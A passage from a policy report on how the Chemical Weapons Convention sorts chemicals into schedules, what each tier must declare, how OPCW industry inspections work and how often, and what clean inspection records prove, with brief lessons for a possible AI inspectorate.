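In 1992, as part of a bargain, the chairman also took the three exempted chemicals off Schedule 3, so they are on no schedule. Some delegations had wanted to delete six chemicals from Schedule 3, including two ingredients of nitrogen mustards, a group of blister agents. Others thought those two belonged on Schedule 2, given their risk and the amounts that industry made. The chairman left them on Schedule 3. The Conference on Disarmament note adds that this compromise should be read together with another concession, under which companies that use Schedule 3 chemicals but do not make them have nothing to declare. There was a good case under the treaty's own criteria for putting the two ingredients on Schedule 2, but the chairman seems to have kept them off it to get a deal.

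### From toxicity to risk

The negotiators had begun with a simpler scale. Their drafts divided poisons into "super-toxic lethal", "other lethal" and "other harmful" chemicals, with limits taken from an earlier American and Soviet paper. The limits were based on the median lethal dose, the amount that kills half of a group of test animals. A chemical was "super-toxic lethal" if this dose, injected under the skin, was 0.5 milligrams or less per kilogram of body weight, and "other lethal" if it was above 0.5 but no more than 10 milligrams. Inhaled poisons had equivalent limits. Because published studies measured toxicity in different ways, delegations agreed on standard test procedures in 1982.

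Mustard gas did not fit neatly into the toxicity categories. A footnote in the 1989 draft warned that the thresholds might have to change slightly, after measurements were taken, so that mustard gas would count as super-toxic. The negotiators had evidently already chosen its category and were willing to adjust the threshold to match. Toxicity was also a poor guide to precursors, which matter because of what they can be made into, and it had nothing to do with trade.

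In 1985 Sweden proposed sorting chemicals into three groups, each with its own rules for declarations and inspections. The groups were based on risk, meaning how far people had used a chemical for weapons or might do so. Delegations discussed the plan in 1986 and built its basic approach into their draft. By the end of 1989, Bernauer could summarise the schedules in a table with columns for risk and civil use.

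For a time, the draft also had a fourth list, for extremely poisonous chemicals that nobody had yet turned into weapons. Its supporters wanted to catch future weapons early and to find factories whose safety systems and other equipment would let them switch quickly to making nerve agents.

Western chemical companies opposed the fourth list to protect their secrets. It would have opened sensitive research laboratories, especially those of drug companies, to inspections almost as intrusive as those for Schedule 2. Critics of the list also had a good practical argument. Thousands of chemicals might have qualified, and for many of them nobody had measured the toxicity precisely. Some existed only as by-products.

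Delegations dropped the fourth list in 1989 and moved the idea into one part of Schedule 2, where they could agree on only one chemical, amiton. The finished treaty has three poisons on Schedule 2: amiton, BZ and an industrial by-product called PFIB. Dropping the fourth list probably did more for commercial interests at the expense of coverage than any other choice in the negotiations. But a list of several thousand half-studied chemicals would have been very hard to enforce.

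### Companies and trial inspections

The chemical industry took little interest in the talks until about 1987, when the Soviet Union accepted inspections on its territory and a treaty looked possible. That October the U.S. Chemical Manufacturers Association, which represented about 90 percent of American chemical manufacturing, announced its support for a treaty. It also asked for protection of trade secrets and opposed any expansion of the planned inspections. Bernauer calls supporting the treaty a hard choice for companies, since it would cost them money and might expose their secrets.

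Industry groups from North America, Europe, Japan and Australia met delegations in Geneva in June 1989. At a conference in Canberra that September, the world's chemical industry jointly endorsed the treaty for the first time. Companies lobbied and governments listened, but the record does not show that governments explicitly agreed to treat bulk chemicals more lightly in exchange for the industry's support.

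Companies also had information the negotiators needed, because sorting chemicals by commercial use required knowing who made what. Governments collected figures from their industries and shared them. France, for example, gave the Conference on Disarmament (1992) data on the manufacture and use of chemicals on all three schedules.

Meanwhile, governments tried out the proposed inspections on real factories. Eighteen countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, reported on trial inspections they had carried out, largely at home and in 1988 and 1989. Most were at plants that made or used Schedule 2 chemicals. One difficulty was deciding what counted as the facility, especially where a plant made many products. The trials also suggested that auditing a company's records could reduce the need for samples. They probably influenced the inspection procedures more than the lists, but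 they gave governments and companies some idea of what putting a chemical on Schedule 2 would involve.

### Plants that make nothing on the lists

The three schedules left a gap. Inspectors would have no reason to routinely visit a modern multi-purpose plant that made no scheduled chemicals, even if it could quickly switch to making them.

In 1988 West Germany proposed short-notice checks at plants chosen at random from national registers of the chemical industry. It tested the idea the following June and reported that inspectors could finish a check within a few hours. Critics objected that the registers might include thousands of irrelevant plants, and some did not trust the inspectorate to choose its own targets. In 1989 Britain suggested that governments request the visits instead, up to a quota, and that the visits also cover military sites. Critics of this proposal thought it was too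 similar to a challenge inspection.

Delegations were still divided in June 1992. The Conference on Disarmament note lists their slogans, from "deep and narrow" through "broad and shallow" to "nothing beyond Schedule 3 facilities". The chairman concluded that nobody could settle such practical questions in theory, but that hastily settling for the least that all delegations would accept might seriously harm the treaty.

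The chairman's solution mostly placed light obligations on a wide range of plants. Countries would list every plant site that made more than a set amount of unscheduled organic chemicals. A lower limit would apply to plants making chemicals that contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, elements found in many chemical weapons. Inspections would begin only in the fourth year after the treaty came into force, unless members decided otherwise in the third. This is how the residual class of "other chemical production facilities" came into the Convention. The class does part of what the fourth list was meant to do by covering plants that might be able to make weapons, without requiring anyone to predict which poisons they would make.

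### Why the sorting works

Negotiators settled much of the sorting by bargaining, and another chairman might have put several chemicals in different schedules. The tiers are still workable because the negotiators had most of the arguments about danger and trade before inspections began. An inspector who takes a sample at a factory does not have to decide whether the substance poses a "significant" risk or only a risk. A laboratory identifies the molecule and a chemist compares it with the schedules, including the chemical families they list, so laboratories in rival countries should get the same answer.

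Both abandoned schemes would have been harder to apply. The toxicity categories would have required animal tests before anyone could classify a new substance, and the fourth list depended on guesses about future weapons. Laboratory analysis can establish which schedule applies to a chemical, though not why a company has it or whether it has too much. A company that disputes the schedule has to show that the chemists identified the wrong molecule.

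## What each tier must declare and what inspectors may do

For a chemical on a given schedule, a site's obligations depend mostly on how much of it the site handles in a year. The Verification Annex, a technical appendix to the treaty, sets out the details in four parts, one for each tier. The rules get lighter from Schedule 1 down to the other chemical production facilities (OCPFs). The U.S. government says this is because the lower tiers pose less risk to the treaty and are less feasible to check, since industry makes so much more of the chemicals in them.

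| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 | OCPFs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare a site above (per year) | 100 g for research or medicine; any amount for protection or at the main facility | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine |
| Inspect a site above (per year) | Every declared facility | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
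| Minimum notice | 24 hours before arrival in the country | 48 hours before arrival at the site | 120 hours before arrival at the site | 120 hours before arrival at the site |
| Maximum length | No limit | 96 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Facility agreement | Compulsory | Yes, unless both sides agree to do without | Only if the inspected country asks | Only if the inspected country asks |
| Access to records | Yes | Yes, "as appropriate" | If both sides agree | If both sides agree |
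| Sampling | Under the facility agreement | "Shall" take place | "May" take place | "May" take place |
| Trade limits | States Parties only, with 30 days' notice and no re-export | States Parties only | End-use certificate for sales to other countries | None |

A facility agreement is a written arrangement between the OPCW and the inspected country about how inspectors will work at one site. The two sides can also agree to extend an inspection beyond its time limit.

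### Schedule 1: one tonne per country

A country may hold Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection against chemical weapons. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 1 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, which is the annex's Part VI, also limits each country to a combined total of one tonne of these chemicals at any time. A country may not acquire more than one tonne in a year, whether by production, import or removal from old weapons stocks.

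Most production has to happen at a "single small-scale facility" that the government has approved. No reaction vessel there may hold more than 100 litres, and vessels larger than 5 litres may hold no more than a combined 500 litres. The production lines must not be set up to run continuously. The U.S. government explains that these limits make large-scale production difficult in practice, so inspectors do not have to rely on the facility's records alone.

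There are three exceptions to the single facility:

- One other approved facility may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes.
- Further approved facilities may each make between 100 grams and 10 kilograms a year for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals.
- Laboratories may each make less than 100 grams a year for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals, with no declarations and no routine inspections.

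The laboratory exception leaves a gap, since Part VI sets no limit on the number of such laboratories. The U.S. government believes routine checks on such small amounts would not be feasible. National law can cover some of what the OPCW leaves out. According to the UK National Authority's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance*, anyone in Britain who wants to possess a Schedule 1 chemical needs a licence, with limited exemptions for things like medical test kits. Officials visit the premises before granting one.

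A government must declare a new Schedule 1 facility at least 180 days before the facility starts work, and supply diagrams and an equipment list. It then reports every year on what the facility made, used and stored, and on plans for the coming year. The OPCW checks these reports by visiting the facility and monitoring it with on-site instruments.

These visits require 24 hours' notice, or 72 hours for the first one, according to *General Provisions for Verification Measures Pursuant to Articles IV, V and VI*, a copy of the treaty text from the Federation of American Scientists. The notice period ends when the team reaches the country's point of entry, usually an airport. The host then has up to 12 hours to get the team to the site, so a facility given 24 hours' notice may have as much as 36 hours to prepare.

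Countries may trade Schedule 1 chemicals only with other States Parties, and both sides must tell the OPCW 30 days ahead. Medical and diagnostic shipments of up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin are the one exception to the 30-day rule and need notice only by the time of transfer.

### Schedule 2: exact quantities

Schedule 2 has three pairs of thresholds, each with one for declaration and another, ten times higher, for inspection. The lowest pair is for BZ, the middle pair is for the other two poisons, and the highest is for the precursors (Schedule 2B), whose declaration threshold is 1 tonne a year. The U.S. government says that the OPCW should have as much information as possible about plants handling these chemicals, but that small amounts are impractical to verify and pose less of a risk.

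The thresholds apply to any site that produces, processes or consumes the chemical, so a manufacturer's customers may also have to declare. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, a site counts as above a threshold if it exceeded it in any of the previous three calendar years or plans to exceed it in the next one.

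The declaration names the site, its owner and each relevant plant. It gives each plant's production capacity, the exact quantity of each chemical, and what the chemical was for, including the types of product made from it and the countries that bought it.

Governments must report on each year's activity within 90 days of the year's end. Forecasts are due 60 days before the year begins, and a site that later plans extra work must declare it at least five days before starting. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) reviews the reports on past activity as of 31 March 2026, the deadline for declaring 2025 activity.

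Smaller amounts still appear in the national totals. Each government reports how much of each Schedule 2 chemical its country made, processed, used, imported and exported, and breaks down the trade figures by partner country. The OPCW can therefore compare one country's exports with another's imports. To compile the totals, the UK National Authority requires companies to report any quantity above zero, but sites that report only for this purpose are not inspected.

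### The five risk factors

A Schedule 2 site above the inspection threshold first receives an initial inspection. During that visit the inspectors assess how much risk the site poses, which helps determine the "frequency and intensity" of later inspections. Part VII tells them to consider five factors:

1. how toxic the scheduled chemicals are, and any products made from them
2. how much of the scheduled chemicals the site usually stores
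3. how much it usually stores of the ingredients for making them
4. how much its Schedule 2 plants are able to produce
5. how readily the site could start making, storing and loading toxic chemicals

Two factories might each use 15 tonnes of the same Schedule 2B chemical a year. One turns it into ink on a production line that can do nothing else, and keeps a week's supply. The other is a multi-purpose plant with equipment suited to very toxic materials, and keeps several months' supply. Both exceed the inspection threshold by the same amount, but inspectors should give the second more attention because of how much it stores and what it could switch to making.

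The first four factors are mostly matters of measurement or chemistry, while the fifth requires an engineer's judgement. *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the UK National Authority's guide for British businesses, lists things inspectors commonly ask about, including vapour detectors, air filters, high-security fencing, the first-aiders' qualifications and the address of the nearest hospital. A plant that secretly handles very poisonous substances would need better safety equipment than its declared products justify.

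Part VII does not weight the factors, and it allows inspectors to consider others, so two teams could reasonably disagree about the same site. But the listed factors are all physical, and none concerns a company's reputation or a government's foreign policy. That probably makes the assessment easier for the inspected country to accept, though it also means that the listed factors don't take into account a country's history of cheating.

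### Schedule 3 and the unscheduled chemicals

Schedule 3 rules apply only to producers. A site that makes more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year must declare it, and a site that makes more than 200 tonnes can be inspected. Companies report their output in broad ranges instead of exact figures, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 3 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*. One range is 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, so a site could increase production from 1,100 to 9,000 tonnes without changing its entry.

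Countries may sell Schedule 3 chemicals, but not Schedule 2 chemicals, to the few states outside the Convention. The buyer's government must first certify what the chemical is for and who will use it, and that nobody will resell it to another country.

The declarations for OCPFs are even less detailed. A government lists every site that makes more than 200 tonnes a year of unscheduled organic chemicals, and every site with a plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of a single such chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. It leaves out sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Other Chemical Production Facilities*, the list gives each site's owner, address, main activities, approximate number of plants and the range its output falls in. The government does not have to name the chemicals or forecast next year's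 production.

These light declarations suit a class of mostly harmless chemicals, but they leave inspectors a lot to find out during the visit. The UK National Authority warns companies that a team will arrive with little or no knowledge of the site's manufacturing processes.

### How single words change an inspection

*General Rules of Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, lists the basic rights that apply to all inspections. Inspectors may go anywhere on the site, choose what to look at, read relevant records and interview staff while government representatives listen. They may ask for photographs and samples, but the site's employees normally take them. Inspectors may not operate any equipment.

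Where the rules for a particular tier differ from the general ones, the tier's rules take precedence. The differences often come down to a word or two:

- **Sampling.** At a Schedule 2 site, sampling and analysis "shall be undertaken" to check for undeclared scheduled chemicals. At Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs they "may be undertaken", and samples can go to an outside laboratory only if the inspected country agrees.
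- **Records.** Access to records "shall be provided, as appropriate" at a Schedule 2 site. In the lower two tiers, inspectors see records when both sides agree that it would help.
- **The rest of the site.** Inspectors concentrate on the declared plants. If something elsewhere on a Schedule 2 site puzzles them and they ask to see it, the host must grant access, within the facility agreement or the rules that protect secrets. In the lower tiers the two sides negotiate how much the team may see.
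- **The declared plant itself.** At an OCPF, the host may restrict what inspectors see even in the plant they came to inspect.

The visit also has a narrower purpose below Schedule 2. Inspectors at every industrial site check the declaration and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. At Schedule 2 sites alone, the annex also requires them to verify that nobody has diverted the declared chemical to a forbidden use, which is hard to do without records.

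These distinctions matter less in practice than on paper. The UK guide reports that inspectors take samples only occasionally, despite the "shall", and mostly at Schedule 2 sites. It also says that inspectors normally examine company records in every tier, covering the previous three calendar years at Schedule 2 sites and only the last one at Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs.

A country has good reason to share records even where it could refuse. If inspectors can't reach a conclusion because records are missing or they were refused access, they can report an "uncertainty". The UK guide says this is very rare and suggests to every other State Party that the country is breaking the treaty. The OPCW's Director-General must ask the government for an explanation, and must inform the Executive Council if the doubt remains. In Britain the company could also face prosecution.

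### Letting inspectors in without giving away secrets

Inspectors at a chemical plant may see production methods, customer lists and unreleased products that competitors would pay for. Companies would probably not accept inspectors without some protection for this information. The Convention protects it by limiting what inspectors see and controlling what happens to the information afterwards.

**Managed access** lets the host hide sensitive things as long as it answers the inspectors' question by some other means. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* contains the full rules, and the parts of the annex on Schedule 2 and OCPFs refer back to them. The host may, for example:

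- remove papers from offices
- cover equipment and displays
- log off computers
- have inspectors choose a certain number of buildings to enter instead of seeing them all
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to certain areas
- restrict the analysis of samples to whether they contain scheduled chemicals or their breakdown products

The restriction on analysis is particularly useful to a company with a secret formula, because inspectors can confirm that a product contains no scheduled chemicals without learning what it does contain. The test can be this narrow only because the treaty lists the chemicals to look for. AI inspectors would need something equally definite to look for before they could give developers the same protection.

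A host that hides something must also make "every reasonable effort" to show that the hidden object has nothing to do with a violation. If a company has covered a new reactor, for instance, it might lift part of the cover or let the team look into the room from the doorway. The UK National Authority advises companies to hide things sparingly, because doing so routinely will make inspectors suspicious and lead to more questions.

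The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* sets the rules for handling information. Inspectors may request only what they need for their task, and may not record unrelated things they happen to see. Their reports contain only facts about compliance. Sensitive plans and photographs can stay locked up at the plant between visits. OPCW staff must not disclose what they learned, even after they leave, and they sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after their employment ends.

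The OPCW's policy (2017) sorts confidential information into three levels, called "restricted", "protected" and "highly protected". Production process diagrams and detailed customer lists would usually be in the highest level. The country that supplies the information chooses the level, but it may not use secrecy to conceal a violation. At the end of a visit in Britain, officials check that the inspectors have erased their computers' hard drives and are not taking documents away without the company's consent.

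The protection is incomplete. Other States Parties routinely receive the annual declarations, so a company must trust many governments as well as the inspectors. If an OPCW employee leaks a secret, the Director-General can punish the employee and, in serious cases, waive their legal immunity. But the OPCW accepts no liability, so the company cannot expect compensation from it.

### A worked example

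Suppose a factory starts making a Schedule 2B chemical. It makes 0.5 tonnes in its first year, 5 tonnes in its second and 12 tonnes in its third. A separate company next door makes 150 tonnes a year of an unscheduled organic chemical that contains phosphorus, and no other chemicals. Taking each year's output on its own, the rules give these results:

| Yearly output | What the OPCW receives | Routine OPCW inspection |
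|---|---|---|
| 0.5 tonnes of the Schedule 2B chemical | Only a contribution to the national total | No |
| 5 tonnes of the Schedule 2B chemical | A declaration of the site, with exact quantities and uses | No |
| 12 tonnes of the Schedule 2B chemical | A declaration of the site, with exact quantities and uses | Yes, for up to 96 hours at 48 hours' notice |
| 150 tonnes of the phosphorus chemical | An entry on the OCPF list, with output "under 200 tonnes" | No |

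Some of this happens earlier because of the forecasts. By early November of the first year, the government must declare the factory's plan to make 5 tonnes in the second. A year later, it must declare the plan to make 12 tonnes in the third. As Part VII is worded, that second forecast makes the factory eligible for inspection before it has made more than 10 tonnes in any year.

At 5 tonnes, the factory gets no international inspectors. If it were in Britain, the UK National Authority would make a preliminary visit, as it does for newly declared Schedule 2 sites, to explain the rules. At 12 tonnes, the OPCW must carry out an initial inspection. A team usually has two to four members, or up to six if it will analyse samples.

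The inspectors tour the plant and check whether its records match its stock. If the plant began the year with empty tanks, made 12 tonnes of a chemical, sold 8 and used 3 in its own products, 1 tonne should be left. If the tanks hold only 0.4 tonnes, the company has to account for the other 0.6, perhaps with records of waste or production losses. The inspectors also check that there are no Schedule 1 chemicals on the site.

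The factory cannot escape inspection by quickly cutting its output. If it drops back to 0.5 tonnes in the fourth year and stays there, the 12 tonnes from the third year still count through the sixth. It is below both thresholds again only in the seventh year.

The neighbour produces far more but has lighter obligations. Its government reports the company's name, address and main activities, and that it has one plant making a phosphorus chemical, but not which chemical. The neighbour could be inspected if it made more than 200 tonnes of the phosphorus chemical. It could also be inspected if it made another 60 tonnes of ordinary unscheduled organic chemicals, because its total would then be 210 tonnes. Inspectors would have to give 120 hours' notice and finish within 24 hours.

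Inspectors visiting the factory have no right to enter the phosphorus plant next door, because different companies run the two and the UK guide defines a plant site as a group of plants under one operational control. If one company ran both, they could form a single site. Inspectors who came for the Schedule 2B chemical and found something puzzling could then ask to see the phosphorus plant, even though it makes too little to be inspected on its own.

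## How routine inspection of industry has worked

A routine inspection starts with a notice from the OPCW to the country's National Authority. According to NACWC's *Verification*, a guide for Indian companies, India's authority acknowledges the notice within an hour, then tells the company when the inspectors will arrive, who they are and which Indian officials will escort them. Refusing, delaying or obstructing an inspection is an offence under Indian law.

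Some of the escorts arrive early to help the company prepare a briefing, which an employee presents to the inspectors. The briefing and a tour of the site should together take no more than three hours. The briefing can cover the site's layout, the production process, evacuation routes, where the company keeps its records, and all the scheduled chemicals on the site, including any the company has not declared.

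The inspectors then compare records of production, purchases, sales and use to see whether the quantities add up, but only for the products under inspection.

At the end of an inspection in India, the inspectors write a preliminary report. National officials and the company review it, and the team leader and an Indian official sign it. The OPCW sends a final report within 10 days and invites comments. These reports are confidential, so outsiders rely mostly on yearly totals.

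Most inspections seem to be uneventful. Britain received five in 2025, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). Three were at producers of unscheduled organic chemicals and two at the government's defence laboratory at Porton Down. None left an unresolved issue, and the OPCW acknowledged "first-class co-operation" at every site.

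### How the OPCW chooses sites

Inspectors can return often to Schedule 1 facilities because there are so few of them. The risk that inspectors find on their initial visit to a Schedule 2 site helps determine how soon they return. The OPCW's annual report for 2024 (OPCW, 2025) lists the method for assessing that risk among the topics governments discussed during the year, so they have apparently not settled it.

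For Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs, the OPCW makes a random draw in which some sites have better odds than others. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives three weighting factors for OCPFs:

- a fair geographical spread of inspections
- what the OPCW knows about each site and its activities
- proposals from States Parties

Random selection has a diplomatic advantage because an inspected company has no reason to think anyone suspects it. It also means a company cannot be sure of avoiding inspection.

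Some sites belong to both of the lower tiers. Under an approach the OPCW set out in 2014, an inspection under one tier's rules also counts under the other's, so inspectors are less likely to return soon.

The treaty also limits how many routine inspections a country can receive each year at its Schedule 3 sites and other chemical production facilities (OCPFs). The limit is three plus 5 percent of the sites the country has declared in those two tiers, or 20, whichever is lower. Inspections of Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 sites do not count towards it.

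| Sites the country declares in the two tiers | Three plus 5 percent | Most visits in a year | Largest share of sites visited | Shortest average gap between visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5 | 3 | 30 percent | 3.3 years |
| 100 | 8 | 8 | 8 percent | 12.5 years |
| 1,000 | 53 | 20 | 2 percent | 50 years |

The limit on visits reaches its maximum of 20 when a country has 340 sites. A country can add factories beyond that without accepting more visits, so inspectors see a smaller share of its industry. This protects companies in the big industrial countries from carrying most of the burden. It also means that governments with the largest chemical industries have the most places to hide something and the lowest chance of a visit to any one of them.

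By NACWC's count, India received the maximum of 20 visits to Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs in both 2014 and 2017, and 19 in four other years.

Smaller countries can reach their inspection limits too. In 2024 Britain had 69 organisations that declared production of unscheduled organic chemicals and one that declared a Schedule 3 chemical. If each had one site, Britain's limit was 6.5 inspections, or six in practice, and it received six. By the same calculation, it also appears to have reached its limit in 2015, 2016 and 2019.

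### How often inspectors come

The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 2024, each at a different site. Its annual report gives the number of inspections, sites and inspector-days in each tier. The averages and probabilities in this table are calculated from those figures.

| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 | OCPFs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sites open to inspection | 28 | 229 | 374 | 4,441 |
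| Inspections in 2024 | 11 | 42 | 10 | 137 |
| Share of sites visited | 39 percent | 18 percent | 3 percent | 3 percent |
| Inspector-days in total | 229 | 755 | 98 | 1,141 |
| Inspector-days per visit | 21 | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| Average years between visits | 2.5 | 5.5 | 37 | 32 |
| Chance of at least one visit in ten years | 99 percent | 87 percent | 24 percent | 27 percent |

An average OCPF visit takes about 8 inspector-days, or just under three days for a team of three, although the inspection itself must finish within 24 hours. The extra time probably goes to report writing and some other work, which NACWC explains do not count towards the limit.

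OCPFs get the shortest visits but take 51 percent of the inspector-days spent on industry, because there are so many of them. Schedule 2 sites take 34 percent, although they make up less than 5 percent of the sites open to inspection. Averaged over all the sites in each tier, a Schedule 2 site receives 3.3 inspector-days a year, about 13 times as many as an OCPF, which receives about a quarter of a day.

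The two lowest tiers receive almost the same scrutiny. Schedule 3 sites, like OCPFs, each receive about a quarter of an inspector-day a year, and inspectors visit them slightly less often. The Convention sets four levels of scrutiny for industry, but inspectors applied roughly three in 2024. Anyone designing tiers for another technology should consider the inspection budget as well as the legal text, since a tier means little if its sites get the same attention as those in the tier below.

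If inspectors visit a share *p* of sites each year, a site's chance of at least one visit in ten years is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰. For OCPFs, *p* is 137 ÷ 4,441, or about 0.031. The chance of no visit in ten years is therefore 0.969¹⁰, or about 0.73, so the chance of at least one is about 27 percent.

The calculation assumes that the numbers of sites and visits stay at their 2024 levels, that all sites in a tier have the same odds of inspection, and that a visit in one year doesn't affect the odds in the next. None of these assumptions is quite true. Inspectors return sooner to riskier Schedule 2 sites, and a recent visit lowers the odds for some sites in the lower tiers. If inspectors visited every site in each of the two lowest tiers before returning to any in that tier, the ten-year figures would be 27 percent for Schedule 3 and 31 percent for OCPFs.

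A plant's location makes a bigger difference to how often it is inspected. Britain had about 69 plants producing unscheduled organic chemicals, and they received 13 inspections from 2023 to 2025. At that rate inspectors would visit each plant about once every 16 years, twice as often as the world average for such plants. A similar plant in a country with 1,000 sites could expect to wait at least 50 years for an inspection.

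### Fewer visits since the pandemic

The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year from 2015 to 2019. The pandemic reduced the number to 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021, before it rose to 160 in 2022, 196 in 2023 and 200 in 2024. In 2025 the OPCW again carried out 200 inspections, 11 of them at Schedule 1 facilities, 49 at Schedule 2 sites, 10 at Schedule 3 sites and 130 at OCPFs, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). From 2020 to 2025, it carried out 528 fewer inspections than it would have at the pre-pandemic rate.

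The 2025 inspections took place in 39 countries. At the end of 2024, 80 countries had at least one site open to inspection, so about half of them probably had no industry inspections in 2025.

Inspection teams save money by inspecting two sites on one trip. They made 54 such trips in 2024, compared with 60 in 2019 and 21 in 2021.

In November 2025, the Conference of the States Parties approved a budget with 210 industry inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027 (OPCW, 2025). India's *Agenda Item 13* (2025), a statement to the same meeting, argues that 241 would restore the old level rather than increase it. India proposed paying for this with money left over from 2024. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* also supports a return to 241.

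In March 2026 the Director-General warned that the OPCW might not carry out all 210 inspections planned for that year because of worsening security, rising travel costs and restrictions in several countries.

The OPCW is also short of money. Late payments forced it to use up its entire cash reserve in October 2025, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session* (2025). Even when full, the reserve covers only about five weeks of work. The shortage was worse a year later, when the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). The 2026 budget set aside about €33 million for all verification, including work on old weapons. A shortage this large makes 241 inspections in 2027 look doubtful.

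Even at 241 visits a year, inspectors would rarely visit most OCPFs. If all 41 extra visits went to OCPFs, an OCPF's chance of a visit in ten years would rise from 27 to 34 percent.

### What inspectors find

None of the 200 inspections in 2024 ended with an "uncertainty", the formal finding that inspectors could not reach a conclusion. Eleven raised issues that needed further attention. In 108, the inspectors recommended that the country put more information in its declarations. Mistakes in declarations also led inspectors to make three visits to OCPFs that did not qualify for inspection.

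Few of these results depended on chemical analysis. Inspectors took samples on six of the 200 visits. They had sampled 11 times in 2015, but the number had fallen to six by 2019, before the pandemic nearly stopped sampling. The OPCW carried out another six sampling missions in 2025, at least one of them at a British OCPF. On the great majority of visits, inspectors rely on records, interviews and what they can see.

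Many governments also send their reports late. Of the 102 countries that submitted declarations of past activities in 2024, 76 met the deadline. However, the lists of OCPFs had up-to-date entries for 99.5 percent of the sites.

The trade figures are much less reassuring. States Parties reported 1,613 transfers of Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals among themselves for 2023, of which 807 were above the declaration threshold. The exporter's and importer's figures did not match for 567 of those 807 transfers (70 percent), and the mismatches involved 89 countries.

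A mismatch can arise without anyone diverting a chemical to a weapons programme. If a shipment leaves port in December and arrives in January, the exporting and importing countries may report it in different years. Britain collects figures on even the smallest quantities, but a trading partner might not. The governments may also have made mistakes.

But a diversion could look the same. If someone in the importing country hid 20 tonnes of a chemical, the importer's figure would be 20 tonnes lower than the exporter's, and the OPCW would have one more mismatch among hundreds. Checking one country's figures against another's is a useful way to detect diversion only if the figures usually agree. The OPCW is working with governments to reduce the number of mismatches, which seems at least as useful as adding a few inspections.

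Trade reports can be accurate, as those for Schedule 1 chemicals show. Countries declared 29 transfers of these chemicals in 2023, and both the sending and receiving countries reported 28 of them. Mistakes are easier to avoid when there are so few shipments and both governments must give notice in advance. By comparison, countries declared transfers of about 9,300 tonnes of Schedule 2 chemicals and 569,000 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals that year, in hundreds of separate transactions.

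### What a clean record proves

A year without a single "uncertainty" has at least three possible explanations, and the annual report would look the same under each. Inspections may have deterred companies and governments from misusing declared sites, hardly any may have wanted to misuse them, or some may have misused them without the inspectors noticing.

The British government has made both a stronger and a weaker case for inspections. It told the Executive Council in March 2026 that the verification system was "central to reducing chemical weapon risks". The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero describes routine inspection more modestly, as a "confidence-building measure" that helps countries demonstrate that they are keeping their promises. This weaker case can hold even if a determined cheat would probably escape detection, because a country can still gain confidence from its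 neighbour's openness.

A sceptic could argue that these inspections are too weak to catch violations. Inspectors give OCPFs five days' notice, stay for a day, rarely take samples and see only sites that governments have declared. The average OCPF is inspected once every 32 years.

The number of visits matters less to this dispute than how good each visit is at catching a cheat. Suppose that one OCPF in a hundred, or about 44 of them, were secretly making something forbidden, and that the OPCW chose 137 OCPFs at random each year. The chance of finding nothing would depend on how many of the cheats inspectors recognised when they visited:

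| Share of cheats that inspectors would recognise | Chance of a clean year | Chance of ten clean years in a row |
|---|---|---|
| All | 25 percent | About one in a million |
| Half | 50 percent | About one in a thousand |
| One in twenty | 93 percent | 50 percent |

One clean year therefore proves little, even if inspectors never miss anything. Ten clean years would be very strong evidence if inspectors recognised half the cheats, but very weak evidence if they recognised one in twenty.

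Nobody can work out the true share from the annual totals. The 108 requests for better declarations show that inspectors read the paperwork carefully and are willing to criticise it, which is some evidence that they don't simply approve whatever they see. But finding a gap in an honest company's declaration is much easier than finding a production line that a dishonest company has had five days to clean.

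The OPCW already tests chemical laboratories by sending them samples and scoring their answers. It could test inspection teams in a similar way, by sending them to a factory where officials had planted evidence of a violation. The results might be embarrassing, but they would be better evidence of whether inspections detect violations than another year of clean reports. An AI inspectorate could run such tests from the start.

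For two years during the pandemic, inspections ran at about a third of the normal rate, so companies had less reason to worry about a visit. If fear of inspectors were the main thing keeping them honest, some might have cheated. The clean results for 2024 give no sign that they did, though a weak test could have missed it, and travel restrictions may have made cheating harder.

Deterrence also depends on who might cheat. If inspectors recognised half of the cheats they visited, a company that misused an OCPF for ten years would have about a one in seven chance of being caught. That is probably enough to deter a business that makes an ordinary profit and could face prosecution. A government that badly wants chemical weapons might accept the risk, or avoid it by using an undeclared site, as Syria's did.

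Routine inspections do not cover some activities. The Director-General told the Conference in November 2025 that countries do not have to accept regular inspections of their tear gas, so the OPCW cannot verify that they use it only for riot control. He also warned that new technology allows people to develop and make toxic chemicals without any verification, and called this a "new factor of risk".

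The clean record is therefore decent evidence that declared factories mostly do what their governments report, but much weaker evidence about anyone trying to hide something. It also shows that thousands of companies will let foreign inspectors in year after year if the visits are short and predictable, although inspectors are also easiest to deceive on such visits.

### Whether to aim at the riskier plants

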